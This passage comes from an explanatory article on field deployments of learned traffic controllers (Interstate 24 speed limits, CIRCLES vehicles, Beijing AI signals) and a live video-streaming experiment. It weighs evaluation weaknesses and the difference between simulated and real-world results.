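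The split between active and inactive signs is another weak point, because sign activity was simulated for the earlier year and taken from real logs for the later one. If the simulation marked signs as active too often, it would move crashes from the inactive row to the active row without changing the total, and the total did stay almost the same.

The project added lane-control signs, cameras and upgraded traffic signals along with the speed limits. Agencies tend to choose roads with bad recent records for such projects, and those records often improve on their own. The longer baseline also starts around the beginning of 2021, when the pandemic probably still affected traffic.

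Better detection can distort averages too. US DOT reports that recorded incidents rose by 16% and the average clearance time fell by 20%. If the new system picks up more minor incidents, the average can fall without any incident clearing faster.

Alternating the learned and rule-based algorithms week by week would remove most of these problems, because both would run on the same road in the same season. But crashes are so rare that, even if the learned policy reduced them at active signs by 14% compared with the rules, the trial would need about 40 months under each algorithm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing warning accuracy and speed variation would take only weeks.

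### A hundred cars on the same road

In an earlier week-long test on Interstate 24, in November 2022, the CIRCLES project put reinforcement-learning controllers into 100 cars to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These waves often form without any crash or bottleneck, when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder. *Resilient traffic systems* (Work, 2024) reports that they occurred on about 95% of the days studied.

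Ordinary adaptive cruise control keeps the speed and gap the driver sets. In the CIRCLES cars, a computer adjusted those settings as traffic changed, so that a car could slow gently before a wave and leave room for it to die out. Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the CIRCLES trial the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

The effect on other traffic is hard to measure because the 100 cars shared the road with about 160,000 vehicles a day and conditions varied from one morning to the next. One paper attributes lower fuel use to the controllers, but notes that the researchers measured only some cars directly and estimated consumption for the rest. The week-long test was also too short to include many unusual events. It shows that learned controllers can run in ordinary cars on a busy motorway, but provides much weaker evidence about how much they improve traffic.

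### Traffic signals on real streets

In studies of learned signal control, "real-world" can refer to the traffic data rather than to tests on actual roads. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) used a simulator calibrated with traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida. They reduced simulated delay by 4.9% to 19.9% compared with actuated control, depending on the time of day.

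Beijing has put several AI signal systems on real streets in 2026, with large reported gains.

| System | Junctions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Haidian district | 19 | Speed up about 21% and congestion index down about 19%, at 13 of the junctions |
| Chaoyang district | 62 | Delay at main junctions down at least 15% on average |
| Amap, a navigation company, with the traffic police | Nearly 100 | Average stopped time down 19.4% |

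None of the coverage of the Haidian and Chaoyang traffic signal systems in Beijing says that they use reinforcement learning. According to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), the Haidian system uses a large AI model to analyse traffic, produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, and can lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five software agents in the Chaoyang system, which handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. On one main road there, a round trip through 58 signals outside peak hours now involves seven or eight stops, down from 18 or 19.

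Amap's system sends timing suggestions to the police, based on data from people using its navigation app. Part of its gain comes from ordinary traffic engineering. For example, Beijing Daily's *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026) reports that average stopped time at one junction fell by 28.9% after it gained a separate green for southbound traffic, which engineers could add without machine learning.

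The articles also compare the learned controllers with older signals, which they describe as mostly running preset plans. A well-tuned actuated or adaptive signal might have achieved much of the same improvement. The articles don't give the measuring period or compare the results with similar junctions that kept their old signals, so seasonal changes in traffic could account for part of the gains.

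How a controller handles failures matters as much as its average performance. *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a commentary in The Beijing News, notes that the Chaoyang system depends on sensors and network links. It calls for plans that let people take over quickly if equipment or communications fail or the weather causes problems.

### A randomised test on the internet

Researchers can randomly assign different controllers to people watching video at the same time over a computer network, but this kind of experiment is very hard to run on a road. *Learning in situ* (Yan and colleagues, 2020) ran such an experiment on a website that streamed live television to 63,508 people. As in the streaming study by Hamadanian and colleagues, the controller chose the picture quality of each short piece of video. Higher quality takes longer to download, and playback stalls if the stored video runs out.

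One of the controllers had learned by deep reinforcement learning in an emulator, a program that imitates network connections. On the live service, it and other sophisticated methods struggled to beat a simple rule that chose video quality based on how much video was already buffered. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of reproducing the variety of real internet connections in training. Stalls were so rare, and viewing times so uneven, that telling similar controllers apart took years' worth of streamed video.

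They then built a controller that used a neural network only to predict how long each piece would take to download. A conventional planning method used the predictions to pick the quality. They trained the network on data from the live service. This controller outperformed the others, but a version trained in the emulator did much worse on real connections.

This division of labour resembles GNN-MPC, which combines a learned traffic model with a planner. Predictions are easier to correct than policies because the true download time or queue is known soon afterwards, whatever action the controller chose. A policy's mistakes are harder to find because nobody observes the results of the actions it didn't take.

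### Why the simulator and the street differ

The gap between simulation and deployment on Interstate 24 has several sources. The simulated sensors reported one-minute averages, but the real ones report every 30 seconds and the system averages their readings over 90 seconds. The training run had one bottleneck and a single rise and fall in demand, while the real road has several bottlenecks and frequent waves.

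Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between simulated and real traffic readings with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one set of readings would have to shift to match another. If every simulated speed were 60 mph and every real one 50 mph, the distance would be 10 mph. They took ten samples from simulation and ten from real peak periods on different days. The simulated samples were very similar to one another. The real samples varied more, and the gap between simulated and real readings was larger still.

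The policy still worked acceptably, and the low compliance probably helped. If few drivers obey the speed limits, traffic is nearly the same whichever limits the policy posts, so a policy that responds correctly to recorded traffic will usually respond correctly to live traffic too. This made it informative to test the policy on live data without letting it set the limits. The team ran each new version this way for about a month and tested it with the traffic centre's software before release.

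Replaying recorded traffic cannot realistically test a signal controller. Almost every driver obeys a red light, so each decision changes the queues that the next one must handle. The recording contains only the queues that the old signals produced, and a mistake by the new controller can lead to queues that appeared in neither the recording nor the simulator.

Adding disturbances during training can narrow the gap between simulated and real-world performance. In the 2024 paper's tests with miniature vehicles on a model road, a policy trained with random noise in its readings and actions cut travel time at a roundabout by 5% compared with one trained without it. A later version, trained against an adversary, did better still. Another team avoided much of the work of calibrating a simulator by training a cruise controller on recorded journeys, and then ran it in real cars on a motorway.

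### Which systems kept learning

Most of these controllers did not learn on the road.

| System | Where it learned | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate 24 speed limits | Traffic simulator | Frozen policy, with software updates by engineers |
| CIRCLES cars | Before the test | Frozen policy |
| Video streaming, reinforcement learning | Network emulator | Frozen policy |
| Video streaming, learned predictions | Live service | Retrained daily |
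| Amap signals in Beijing | Not stated | Described as able to keep learning |

The Interstate 24 team had released 16 versions of its software by December 2024, some of which refined the control algorithm. People therefore decided when to change the system and could test each change before it reached drivers. The claim about Amap comes from a researcher at Tsinghua University in Eastmoney's *从“车随灯走”到“灯随车动”* (2026). It isn't clear whether the learning would apply to the traffic forecasts or to the signal timings, where it would be much riskier.

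The only direct test of whether continued learning helped comes from the video-streaming service. Yan and colleagues compared their daily retrained predictor with versions that had stopped training months earlier and could not detect a benefit from the newer data, although training on the real network mattered a great deal. They suggest that their audience's connections may have changed little. Results could differ on a road where traffic shifts with the seasons or new construction.
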